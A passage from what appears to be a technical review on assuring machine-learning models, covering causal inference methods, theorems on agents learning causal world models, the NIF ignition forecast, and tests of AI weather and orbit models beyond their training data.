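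Someone who trusts measured accuracy can reply that the developer ran the wrong test. If the operators set the energy by tossing a coin and the developer scored the forecasts on those shots, forecasts of 40% and 30% would score 0.225 and the model's forecasts 0.239. Causal researchers would agree, since a randomised experiment is the most direct way to measure the effect of an action. But the experiment would need about 700 randomised shots to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and full-power shots are few. Most causal methods are for cases where the right experiment is too expensive or dangerous, or has to take place somewhere else.

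### Seeing, doing and imagining

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal account of three kinds of question, associated with seeing, doing and imagining. One question about seeing is how often high-energy shots succeed. The answer is the conditional probability P(success | energy = high), which is 52%. One question about doing is how often shots would succeed if the facility set the energy high regardless of the capsule. Pearl writes this as P(success | do(energy = high)), and the answer is 40%. Questions about imagining are counterfactual, such as whether a particular shot that failed at low energy with a good capsule would have succeeded at high energy.

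A structural causal model can answer all three. It has a rule for how each variable gets its value from other variables and from background influences, and a probability distribution for those influences. One such model for the laser shots has three rules:

1. Quality is good or poor with equal probability.
2. Energy is high with probability 80% if the capsule is good, and 20% if it is poor.
3. The shot succeeds if a random number U between 0 and 1 falls below the success rate for that quality and energy. U stands for everything else that affects the shot.

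A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it helps determine. Here, arrows run from quality to energy, from quality to success and from energy to success.

To answer the question about seeing, an analyst runs all three rules many times and looks only at the runs with high energy. Four in five of these have good capsules. To answer the question about doing, the analyst replaces rule 2 with "energy is high" and keeps the other two rules unchanged. The energy is now unrelated to the capsule's quality, so half of the capsules are good and the success rate is 40%.

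For the counterfactual, the analyst keeps the failed shot's background influences and changes only its energy. The shot failed at low energy with a good capsule, so U was above 0.5. At high energy it would have succeeded if U was below 0.6. One fifth of the range from 0.5 to 1 is below 0.6, so the probability that the shot would have succeeded is 20%.

### Why the log alone cannot settle the question

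Bareinboim and his co-authors prove that data from one level of this hierarchy almost never determine the answers at a higher level. Observational data (seeing) never fully determine the effects of interventions (doing), because for any structural causal model, another model produces the same observational data but different results under some intervention.

The laser log shows why. If nobody recorded capsule quality, the success rates of 52% and 18% would be consistent with three different effects of raising the energy. It could add 34 points, if energy makes all the difference and quality none. It could add 10 points, as in the table. Or it could add nothing, if good capsules succeed 63.3% of the time and poor ones 6.7% at either energy. The log would look the same in all three cases, however many shots it included.

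Even the estimated direction of an effect can be wrong. In an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. But only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, who in this population all have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. About 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died if they had taken the drug.

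The theorem applies to data without assumptions, so observations can still support causal conclusions when combined with assumptions. The adjusted figure of 10 points, for example, came from observations plus an assumption that quality was the only confounder. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of three frameworks for causal inference, notes more generally that predicting the effects of interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to describe associations.

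Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, explain which assumptions justify the adjustment. In their notation it is

P(success | do(energy)) = Σ P(success | energy, quality) × P(quality)

where the sum runs over good and poor capsules. The ordinary conditional probability has P(quality | energy) as its last term, and the difference between the two results is the confounding bias. The adjustment is valid if the chosen variables block every "backdoor path", a route in the graph between energy and success that starts with an arrow into energy, and if energy affects none of them.

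Giving a model every available measurement can violate the last condition. Suppose higher energy helps only by making the capsule implode faster, and the developer adds the measured implosion speed as an input. Among shots with the same speed and capsule quality, energy makes no difference. The model may predict very well, but anyone who uses it as a guide to action will wrongly conclude that raising the energy is useless.

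For more complicated graphs, Pearl's do-calculus provides three rules for converting a question about the effect of an intervention into one about observations. If no sequence of the rules succeeds, no method can get the answer from observations and that graph alone. Bareinboim (2025) describes software for this kind of check, which takes a question, a causal model and some datasets and reports whether they determine an answer. A negative result is useful for assurance because the laboratory then knows that more data of the same kind will not help and that it needs an experiment or a further assumption.

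### Carrying a result to another facility

Researchers often run experiments in one setting to inform decisions in another. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) study when researchers may transfer an effect measured by experiment to a population they can only observe. They call this transportability.

Inspectors at a second laser facility might grade 90% of the capsules as good. If the capsules really are better and nothing else differs, the director there can reweight the first facility's success rates for each capsule quality. High energy would then give a success rate of 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%, and low energy 46%.

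But perhaps both facilities buy from the same factory, and the second one has more lenient inspectors. Then its capsules are no better, and the correct forecasts are still 40% and 30%. Reweighting by grade would make the forecasts 16 points too high. The second facility's grades look the same in either case, so the director has to find out why they differ from the first facility's.

Bareinboim and Pearl represent such knowledge in a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra mark on each variable whose mechanism differs between the two settings. Rules based on the do-calculus then determine whether transport is possible and, if so, by what formula. If the second laser heats capsules in a different way, the mark falls on success itself, and reweighting the first facility's results cannot predict success at the second. They acknowledge that nobody can justify transport without knowing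 what the settings share and where they differ. The engineer who reweighted the reactor's hot and ordinary cases relied on the same kind of knowledge.

### Does a robust agent need a causal model?

Some learned systems adapt well to new conditions even though nobody gave them a causal graph. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent (a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal) must have learned a causal model of its environment if it performs well under a large enough set of changes to that environment.

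Suppose smoke and electrical faults always occur together in a chamber's log, and a technician then releases smoke to test the ventilation. An agent that has learned that faults cause smoke will not report a fault, but one that has learned that smoke causes faults will. The log is consistent with both causal models, but only the first leads to good decisions when the technician intervenes.

The proof shows how to recover causal knowledge from an agent's choices. For example, an agent might earn a point for correctly predicting whether a shot will succeed. A researcher tells it that someone has selected a good capsule and set the energy high, and that a fault will spoil the shot with probability q. The chance of success is then 0.6 × (1 − q). A perfect agent predicts success until this chance falls below one half, which happens when q exceeds 1/6. A researcher who does not know the 0.6 can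 raise q until the prediction changes, then calculate 0.5 / (1 − 1/6) = 0.6. The researcher can recover the rest of the model by asking similar questions about other settings.

A perfect agent's choices reveal the exact graph and probabilities for everything that affects its score. Real agents have some regret, which is the gap between their expected score and the best possible one. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it, and the model may lack weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret under these changes.

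The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must do well under every local intervention on the environment's variables, including hidden ones, and under random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes one variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a value or adding a constant.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the theorem also covers agents that succeed without being told.
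- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, and the agent's decision does not affect that environment. This fits a forecaster but not a plasma controller.
- The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned ones, such as one in which a variable changes how widely the score varies but never its average.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents that affect their environment, such as a robot that moves tools around a factory. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, showed that an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment must contain a model that predicts what its actions will do, and that the model must be more accurate if the goals have more steps. If an agent always achieves at least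 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 steps, its choices reveal the probability of an event with a 50% chance to within about 7.5 percentage points. An agent that only looks one step ahead needs no such model.

The 2025 paper also shows that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. A controller could therefore carry out any task at its own facility and still lack knowledge it would need at another.

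In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) obtains related results for agents that do well on average and sometimes choose at random. When such an agent can see the full state of its environment, its choices reveal the approximate effects of its actions, but they do not in general reveal counterfactuals, even if the agent is perfect. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must track distinctions that its goals never test.

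These theorems are relevant to Breiman's view that nobody needs to know why a model works. Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control is impossible without "understanding", in the sense of a causal model that someone could extract. "Understanding" may be too strong a word. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the theorem concerns only behaviour. A researcher can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but the agent may not use anything like it internally.

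The theorem is most useful to an assessor for ruling out guarantees. If the training data and known physics leave the causal structure undetermined, no training method can guarantee good decisions under every possible change. The theorem is less useful for showing that an agent has learned a causal model, because no finite test can establish that the agent copes with every such change. An agent that only has to cope with a few specified changes may need much less causal knowledge.

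### What the National Academies ask for

Slides on the AI initiative at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) list causal reasoning under "trustworthy", together with verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The National Academies committee on foundation models treats robustness to interventions as a separate challenge. It argues that a good fit to observed data is not enough when operators will act on a model's predictions, for example by changing a set-point or responding to a fault.

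During training, the committee wants developers to use causal graphs based on physics, or else invariance penalties. An invariance penalty worsens a model's training score if the relationship it has learned differs between settings. Suppose the second laser facility has the same mix of capsules but sets the energy by tossing a coin. Energy alone then predicts success rates of 40% and 30% at high and low energy there, against 52% and 18% at the first facility, so a model that uses only energy is penalized. A model that also uses capsule quality predicts 60%, 50%, 20% and 10% at both facilities and is not penalized. The method would miss the problem if both facilities saved their high-energy shots for good capsules to the same extent, because it relies on differences between settings.

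The committee would also connect training to simulators in which developers can intervene, and test each model on a suite of interventions drawn from simulations and historical logs. In the furnace example, however, operators cut the heater power when the chamber gets too hot, so low power and high temperature often occur together in the log. A model could reproduce that pattern and wrongly predict that cutting the power heats the chamber. Logs are more informative where someone changed the power for a reason unrelated to the temperature, such as a scheduled test.

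Finally, the committee asks for evidence of counterfactual fidelity, of relationships that stay stable under the permitted interventions, and of stability when the model works with a controller. To test counterfactual fidelity, a developer can run a simulator twice from the same starting state, change one action in the second run, and check whether the model predicts the difference. The committee hopes such checks will let developers reject a model early if it reproduces past data well but fails when somebody disturbs the system. However, a model can pass by copying a simulator that is wrong.

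### When nobody knows the graph

All of these methods need causal assumptions, and critics ask where laboratories will get them. Engineers know most of the causal graph for a furnace they built, but much less about how smugglers choose routes, cargo and shielding. Learning the graph from data is also difficult. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) concluded that learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensors was "practically intractable" with only a limited number of interventions.

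One reply is that a graph at least exposes its assumptions to criticism, and data can refute some of them. If the laser graph has no arrow from the time of day to success, morning and evening shots with the same energy and capsule quality should succeed equally often. If they do not, the graph is missing something. But several graphs can imply the same patterns, so a graph that passes these checks may still be wrong. Analysts can repeat the calculation with each plausible graph and report whether the decision changes.

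In a blog review, *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes causal graphs as "on/off statements", which do not give the size of an effect, and doubts that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. The meaning of an intervention can indeed be unclear. For example, a facility could improve its capsules by polishing them or by changing supplier, and the two might affect success differently.

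Gelman's point about size matters a great deal for extrapolation. The analyst who fitted a straight line to drop times from the tower had the right causal graph, since height affects the drop time and nothing confounds the two. Experimenters also chose the heights. The line still failed at 100 metres because it had the wrong shape. A causal graph can reveal that a model has left out an important variable, but it cannot give the law for conditions that nobody has measured.

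Gelman prefers multilevel models for carrying results between settings (*Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models*, 2012). These estimate an effect for each setting while assuming that the effects resemble one another. If raising the energy added between 8 and 12 points at each of five facilities, an analyst would expect a similar gain at a sixth and could state how uncertain that is. Such models suit differences that nobody can explain. But if the operators at all five facilities favoured good capsules and nobody recorded quality, pooling the logs would yield a precise estimate with the same bias. An analyst can combine the two approaches, using a graph to decide what to adjust for and a multilevel model to estimate the sizes of the effects.

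### Causes that nobody recorded

Adjustment removes only the confounding that someone has measured. If operators also avoided high energy on days when the laser seemed unreliable, and did not record this, the 10-point estimate is also wrong, and no test on the log would reveal the error.

Sometimes a different measurement can compensate. Bareinboim and Pearl describe the front-door criterion, which uses a variable that lies between the action and the outcome. Suppose nobody recorded capsule quality, but instruments classified each implosion as fast or slow. Nine in ten high-energy shots were fast, against one in ten low-energy shots. Among shots at the same energy, fast implosions succeeded 12.5 percentage points more often than slow ones. Raising the energy therefore increases the share of fast implosions by 80 points, and its effect on success is

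0.8 × 12.5 = 10 points

This answer is correct, and the analyst did not need to know which capsules were good. But the calculation assumes that energy affects success only through speed, and that capsule quality does not directly affect speed. A physicist would probably doubt the second assumption for real capsules.

Another option is to randomise something easier to control. In Bareinboim and Pearl's example, doctors cannot set a person's cholesterol directly, but they may be able to learn its effect on heart disease from an experiment that randomises diet, provided that diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol.

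Missing records can cause a separate bias. If staff are more likely to lose the records of failed shots, and the losses also depend on the energy, no method can recover the effect without further assumptions or outside data. Causal methods therefore do not remove the need for experiments, though they can show which experiment would be most useful.

### A shot that nobody can repeat

Sceptics also object to counterfactuals about individual cases, because nobody can observe both outcomes. The failed shot destroyed its capsule, so no one can repeat the shot on that capsule at high energy. Bareinboim and colleagues agree that no experiment can answer such questions directly. They cite the statistician Philip Dawid among those who doubt that counterfactual statements are meaningful.

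The earlier answer of 20% depended on using the same random number U at both energies. If each energy had its own independent random number, the failure at low energy would give no information about what would have happened at high energy, and the answer would be 60%. Both models predict the same results for every possible experiment. Across all models that fit those results, the answer ranges from 20% to 100%. If physicists can establish that raising the energy never turns a success into a failure, the answer is exactly 20%.

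Most decisions do not need a counterfactual answer. The director choosing the next shot needs the interventional success rates, which experiments can measure. Counterfactuals matter more after an accident, when investigators ask whether a different action would have prevented it. The assurance case should give them the full range, along with any physical assumption that narrows it.

### The simulator as a causal model

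Physicists may reply that they already use causal models. A simulation of a capsule contains rules for how energy, pressure and temperature affect one another, and an engineer can change the energy, keep everything else the same and run it again. Bareinboim and his co-authors accept that scientists who know the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, can use them to answer any causal question.

A surrogate can also have this advantage if engineers vary the energy and capsule quality independently when they generate the training runs. The two are then not confounded, and the surrogate learns the simulated effect of each. In that case, a separate causal graph adds little to the checks that Sandia's analysts already recommend, and the main question is whether the simulation matches reality.

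Confounding can return when a laboratory corrects its simulation with real shots. Suppose the simulation predicts that raising the energy adds 5 points to the success rate, when the true figure is 10. A developer trains a correction on the laser log and leaves out capsule quality. The correction should add 5 points, but it adds 29 to match the log's gap of 34. The combined model then fits held-out shots much better than the simulation did, but it overestimates the effect of raising the energy on the next shot by 24 points, while the simulation underestimated it by 5. To avoid this, the developer would have to include capsule quality in the correction or persuade the operators to choose the energy at random for some shots.

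## Do learned models hold outside the conditions they were trained on?

The laser facility in these examples has a real counterpart, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder until it gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a diamond capsule about 2 millimetres across, which drives the hydrogen fuel inside it inward and can make it fuse. Ignition here means that the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivered to the target. No laboratory had achieved this by late November 2022, when a Livermore team used a neural network to estimate the chance that a new design would. Livermore tested the design on 5 December.

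### Correcting a simulation with 47 shots

The team had started with a simpler method. In *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion*, Humbird, Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 160,000 simulated implosions to learn how seven measurable quantities, such as the neutron yield and the fuel temperature, vary together. They then retrained its last two layers on real shots, so that it could estimate a shot's measured results from its simulated ones. Retraining part of a network for a related task is called transfer learning.

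Humbird and colleagues had data from 47 real shots at the National Ignition Facility (NIF). They added the shots in date order and kept the seven most recent for testing. The average error fell from 110% for the simulations alone to under 7%. The test was fair, but the method depended on new shots having results similar to those of old ones. Humbird and colleagues point out that NIF's designs differed widely while their results fell within a fairly narrow range. A shot that ignited would be outside that range.

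### Learning from shots that went wrong

In August 2021 a NIF shot with 1.9 megajoules (MJ) of laser energy released a record 1.35 MJ of fusion energy. The laboratory tried to repeat it four times, in conditions as close as possible to the original. Divol, a physicist there, reported yields of only 0.25 to 0.7 MJ and traced much of the variation to uneven laser power and capsules that were not quite round. Capsule material also mixed into the hot fuel and cooled it.

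The repeats were disappointing as experiments, but they gave the team its first good data on how much the results of a single design vary. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiment*, describe how they used those data:

1. Run about 30,000 simulations of the capsule, varying eight inputs that represent the X-ray drive and the flaws of a real shot, such as lopsided X-rays or mixing. Most of these are hard to observe directly.
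2. Train a neural network as a surrogate for the simulations.
3. For each real shot, use Bayesian inference to find the combinations of inputs that would explain the measurements. This takes about a million runs of the model, far too many for the simulation itself.
4. Combine the August 2021 shot and its repeats into one probability distribution for the inputs, including how they vary together.
5. Run a few dozen simulations of the new design and use them to partly retrain the surrogate. The team might have only two weeks before a shot, which rules out another 30,000 simulations.
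6. Draw many sets of inputs from the distribution, run each through the retrained surrogate, and count how often the fusion energy exceeds the laser energy.

The method assumes that the new design will have roughly the same flaws as the old one. Kruse, Kur and colleagues report in *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations* that the team modified the distribution only slightly for the new design. In Bareinboim and Pearl's terms, this is a transport assumption that the flaws carry over and the simulated physics accounts for everything that changes. The method also avoids the confounding that a correction fitted to a log of past shots can introduce, because it takes the effect of raising the laser energy from the simulation. Fitting a bell curve to the old design's yields alone would have given an analyst no basis for forecasting a different design.

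The new design was also a fairly small step, with 8% more laser energy (2.05 MJ in total) and a slightly thicker capsule. The laboratory had already fired one shot at this energy, in September 2022. *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) reports that that shot did about as well as the 2021 record, even though its capsule had more than 20 times as many inclusions of heavy material and the implosion was flattened. The designers then adjusted the beams to make the next implosion rounder.

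The researchers designed the fusion experiment using their usual simulations and experience. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* reports that they used machine learning only to predict the result. The model therefore could not bias the choice towards designs whose yield it overestimated.

### Which forecast was on record

The shot released 3.15 MJ, about 2.3 times the 2021 record and within the team's projection of two to three times. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* says the team finished its analysis in late November and showed the probabilities to senior leaders a few days before the shot. The published figures for those probabilities differ.

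| Account | Chance of ignition, December 2022 design | Chance of ignition, August 2021 design |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory director, December 2022 | "Better than 50%" | Not given |
| Laboratory's article, June 2023 | 50.2% | 17.3% |
| Kustowski and colleagues, November 2023 | 48% | 7% |
| Accounts of the team's paper in *Science*, August 2025 | 74% | 0.5% |

The forecast on record before the shot was about 50%. The director, Kim Budil, reported it publicly eight days after the shot. In later accounts, Kruse and colleagues put it at approximately 50%, a talk notice at Imperial College London put it at around 50% a week before the shot, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) put it at slightly better than 50%.

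The 74% estimate came after the shot. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports, from an interview with Humbird, that changes to the model's physics after the shot raised the probability from 50% to 70%. Gizmodo describes this as an increase in accuracy, but a higher probability for an event that has already happened is not evidence of a better model. The changes may well have been improvements, but the team knew the result when it made them, so the 74% cannot be scored as a forecast.

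The estimate for the older design changed even more, from 17.3% to 0.5%. None of the five shots with that design ignited, but this does little to show which estimate is more accurate. All five would fail 39% of the time if each shot had a 17.3% chance of ignition, and 98% of the time if each had a 0.5% chance. The team had also used those shots to build the model, so the shots are not an independent test of it.

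The original forecast, in *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* (Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues, 2023), lists experimental uncertainty, expert judgement, design changes and random variation between shots as sources of its predicted spread, but not errors in the simulation's own physics. If changing the physics could move the forecast by about 25 percentage points, this was a large omission. Oberkampf and colleagues expect this kind of uncertainty to dominate far from the validation domain.

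### How much one success can settle

If a shot ignites, the result favours a forecast of 74% over one of 48% by a factor of 0.74/0.48, or about 1.5. If the two forecasts had seemed equally likely to be right before the shot, the odds would now be about 61 to 39 in favour of the 74% forecast. If one forecast were exactly right, it would take about 20 shots of the same design, on average, for the results to favour that forecast by 20 to 1. NIF fires about ten full-scale fuel shots a year, according to Kustowski and colleagues, and the designers keep changing the design.

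The success is better evidence that the new design was an improvement. It was about seven times as likely under the team's 48% forecast as under one that gave the new design the same 7% chance as the old one. Humbird said at the time that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model".

### The shots that followed

The next full-power shot produced 4% as much energy as the December one, though Scientific American reported that the scientists had not expected it to match. BNN Bloomberg's *Fusion Breakthrough Hits Hurdles as Five Experiments Fail* reported five similar shots without ignition. On 30 July 2023, a repeat with the same laser energy and a better capsule released 3.88 MJ.

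The record of two ignitions in seven shots is not a fair test of either the 48% or the 74% forecast, although taken at face value it would favour the 48% forecast by a factor of about 13. The team forecast the outcome for a capsule with typical flaws, but Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility earns its name for a second time* reports that researchers deliberately used poor capsules in several of the failed shots to study how implosions fail. Deliberately choosing a poor capsule is an intervention, so its outcome needs a separate forecast.

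Kustowski and colleagues then made new forecasts for later shots. In a talk abstract, they wrote that these "begin to form a validation set", but in the slides they wrote that later shots "validated the predictions". The slides plot shots against a region meant to contain half of all outcomes. With a perfectly calibrated model, between one and five of six shots would fall inside such a region 97% of the time. A handful of shots can therefore reveal a large error in the predicted spread but not a moderate one.

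Later results leave little doubt that the first ignition was more than luck. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) counts eight ignitions by late May 2025, including one that released 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser energy. Small improvements in the capsule or laser can have large effects near the ignition threshold, which is why the team had to model flaws in such detail. But the designs and capsules improved over that period, so we can't use the success rate since 2023 to judge whether 48% or 74% was right for December 2022.

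### Forecasts with millions of outcomes

Weather services have far more recorded outcomes than they need to measure the average accuracy of their forecasts, but few examples of the storms and heatwaves that matter most.

Most learned weather models train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its present state, then takes its own output as the next input. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put such a model into operation in February 2025 and reported that it was up to 20% better than its physics-based model on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 with a model that needs 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based one. NOAA found that the model improved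 forecasts of cyclone tracks at longer range but worsened forecasts of cyclone intensity.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can predict a storm stronger than any in its training data. They trained several copies of a model called FourCastNet on reanalysis data from 1979 to 2015. One copy had all the data, while another had the data with every cyclone of Category 3 to 5 removed, the top three categories on the usual five-point scale. They then tested the copies on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

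The copy of the model that had never trained on a strong cyclone forecast strong cyclones as much weaker storms. For a warning service, underestimating a storm is the more dangerous error. Yet this copy was about as accurate on global weather as the copy trained on all the data, so a developer who looked only at average scores would have had no reason to prefer either one.

Sun and colleagues also trained copies of the model with strong cyclones removed from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. These copies kept some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in the affected basin, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. A second paper from the group, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), found a similar pattern in the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicted the rainfall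 eight days ahead, although it was about twice the highest in the training data for the region. The researchers attribute this to similar or stronger storms elsewhere in the training data, and found no evidence that the model had extrapolated from weaker ones.

A storm can fall outside a weather model's training data in two ways. It may be new to one place but similar to storms recorded elsewhere in the data, or it may be stronger than any storm in the data. The tests support some confidence in the model in the first case and very little in the second.

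### Records and warmer climates

Weather breaks records every year, so learned models face conditions beyond their training data even when no storms have been deliberately removed from it. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compares ECMWF's physics-based model with several learned ones, including GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, on heat, cold and wind more extreme than anything in the training period at the same location. The physics-based model had smaller errors on these events at nearly all forecast ranges, although the learned models beat it on many average scores. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew the further the weather exceeded the previous record.

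Scoring forecasts only on days when a record was set can be misleading, because it rewards a forecaster who always predicts records. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the learned models predicted too few records overall, so this choice of days does not explain the whole result.

In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) started three learned weather models from simulated weather in a pre-industrial climate, the present one and one 2.9°C warmer. All three made skilful short-range forecasts in each climate, but in the warmer one, two of them drifted towards colder conditions like those in their training data. A small drift hardly matters in a forecast for next week, but it would ruin a climate projection, which is often used to estimate the global average temperature.

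Adding physics to a learned model helps only partly. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024) describes NeuralGCM, which solves the equations for large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for processes such as clouds. The model responded realistically when the researchers warmed the sea surface by one or two degrees, but not by four. They conclude that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. These two studies compare learned models with simulations and physical expectations because nobody can yet measure the weather of a much warmer world.

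### Disturbing the model on purpose

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2024) asked whether Pangu-Weather had learned how the atmosphere works or only which patterns tend to follow one another. They started the model from average seasonal conditions, which never occur on any actual day, and made four kinds of change.

- They added steady heating over the tropics. The model produced the pattern of winds that theory predicts near the heating, and waves that spread towards the poles.
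- They placed a small disturbance on the winter jet stream over the North Pacific. It grew into a realistic storm with fronts.
- They changed the pressure pattern in still air without changing the wind. Over about six hours, the wind adjusted to balance the pressure.
- They placed areas of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic. These became hurricanes only if the initial disturbance exceeded about 5 hectopascals, and no hurricane formed if the researchers removed all the moisture from the air.

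These are interventions, and the last is especially convincing because the training data contain no example of an Atlantic without moisture. Nobody had given Pangu-Weather a causal graph. But its training data came largely from a physics-based model and included the atmosphere's response to many natural disturbances.

The same model failed a different test. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reports the effect of making extremely small changes to its starting conditions. In physics-based models, such changes grow very fast at first, which limits useful forecasts to roughly two weeks. They did not grow this way in Pangu-Weather, so a researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the weather is predictable without limit. When the changes were about as large as the errors in real observations, Pangu-Weather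 behaved much like physics-based models. Under Parker's idea of adequacy for a purpose, an assessor could accept Pangu-Weather for studying how storms develop and reject it for studying the limits of prediction.

### What the successes had in common

Physics contributed to nearly every success, through either simulations or a reanalysis, but it was not enough by itself. FourCastNet was trained on the same kind of reanalysis with and without strong cyclones, and the version trained without them failed. The successful forecasts were also for events similar to ones in the data. The December 2022 shot followed one at the same laser energy, and the Dubai storm resembled storms elsewhere. The NIF forecast also drew on repeated measurements of one design, since the team could have learned little from a single record shot about how often flaws spoil a good design.

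The fusion case mostly supports the view that learned models should pass the checks built for physics simulations. The team separated the variation between shots from the change in design, so a reader can examine each part. Those checks would also have required an allowance for errors in the simulated physics, which the team did not include. The case partly supports the causal view too, because the simulation served as the causal model. Measured accuracy could contribute little because there was only one outcome to score.

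In weather forecasting, measured accuracy justifies relying on learned models for ordinary days, and explaining the network would add little to the evidence from millions of scored forecasts. The FourCastNet experiment shows that the usual scores are nearly useless for the rarest storms. That experiment also measured accuracy, and it shows that evaluators should withhold the kind of case that matters from training and score the model on it. The perturbation tests support the causal view that assurance requires evidence about interventions, though they suggest that a network can sometimes meet this requirement without an explicit causal model. Formal proof played no part in either field because the doubt was about the atmosphere or the capsule, not whether a program met its specification.

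The NIF forecast is therefore an encouraging precedent for a director considering an untested capsule design only if that design is also a small step from one the laboratory has fired several times. If it is a large step, the laboratory could first forecast the yield of an intermediate design and then fire it.

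## Do causal methods predict interventions and new settings better?

Pangu-Weather responded realistically when researchers heated the tropics or removed the moisture from the air, although nobody had built causal structure into it. If accurate predictors usually learned the right mechanism, their measured accuracy would also be evidence of how well they predict interventions, and causal methods would have little to add. If they do not, it is an open question whether building in causal structure improves predictions. Researchers have looked for mechanisms in models of planets and living cells, but have tested causal methods mostly on records about people.

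### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out in the early 1600s that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could then predict where a planet would be, but not explain why its orbit had that shape. Newton's law of gravitation explained the shape, and also applied to problems that had nothing to do with ellipses. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network trained on orbits makes the same step from predicting orbits to learning the law that explains them.

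Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions in invented solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on solar systems outside the training data.

To find out what it had learned, they used an "inductive bias probe". Many rules fit a small dataset, so the rule a model uses when it has few examples reveals something about what it learned earlier. In the simplest version, a counter moves along a row of five squares, starting on the first. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it on the second square. The researchers gave each square a random label of 0 or 1, briefly retrained the model on a few sequences labelled by their final square, and checked how it labelled the rest. They repeated this with many random labellings.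 A model that keeps track of the square should give those two sequences the same label every time. A transformer trained on such sequences always predicted legal moves but scored only 0.48 for this consistency, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

For planets, the equivalent of the square is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine the next position. Vafa and colleagues retrained the orbit model on 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on those quantities. The retrained model often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar states.

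They also retrained it to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. According to one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. The same search recovered the correct law every time from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

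The researchers found that models trained on the board game Othello often reconstructed the wrong board, but that this board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The models had learned roughly as much about the board as their training task required. This fits Nayebi's point about distinctions that an agent's goals never test.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, worked out why the orbit model failed. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The new model predicted well, but it represented ellipses better than forces until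 they limited how much of the past orbit it could use.

Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × present − previous + a Δt²

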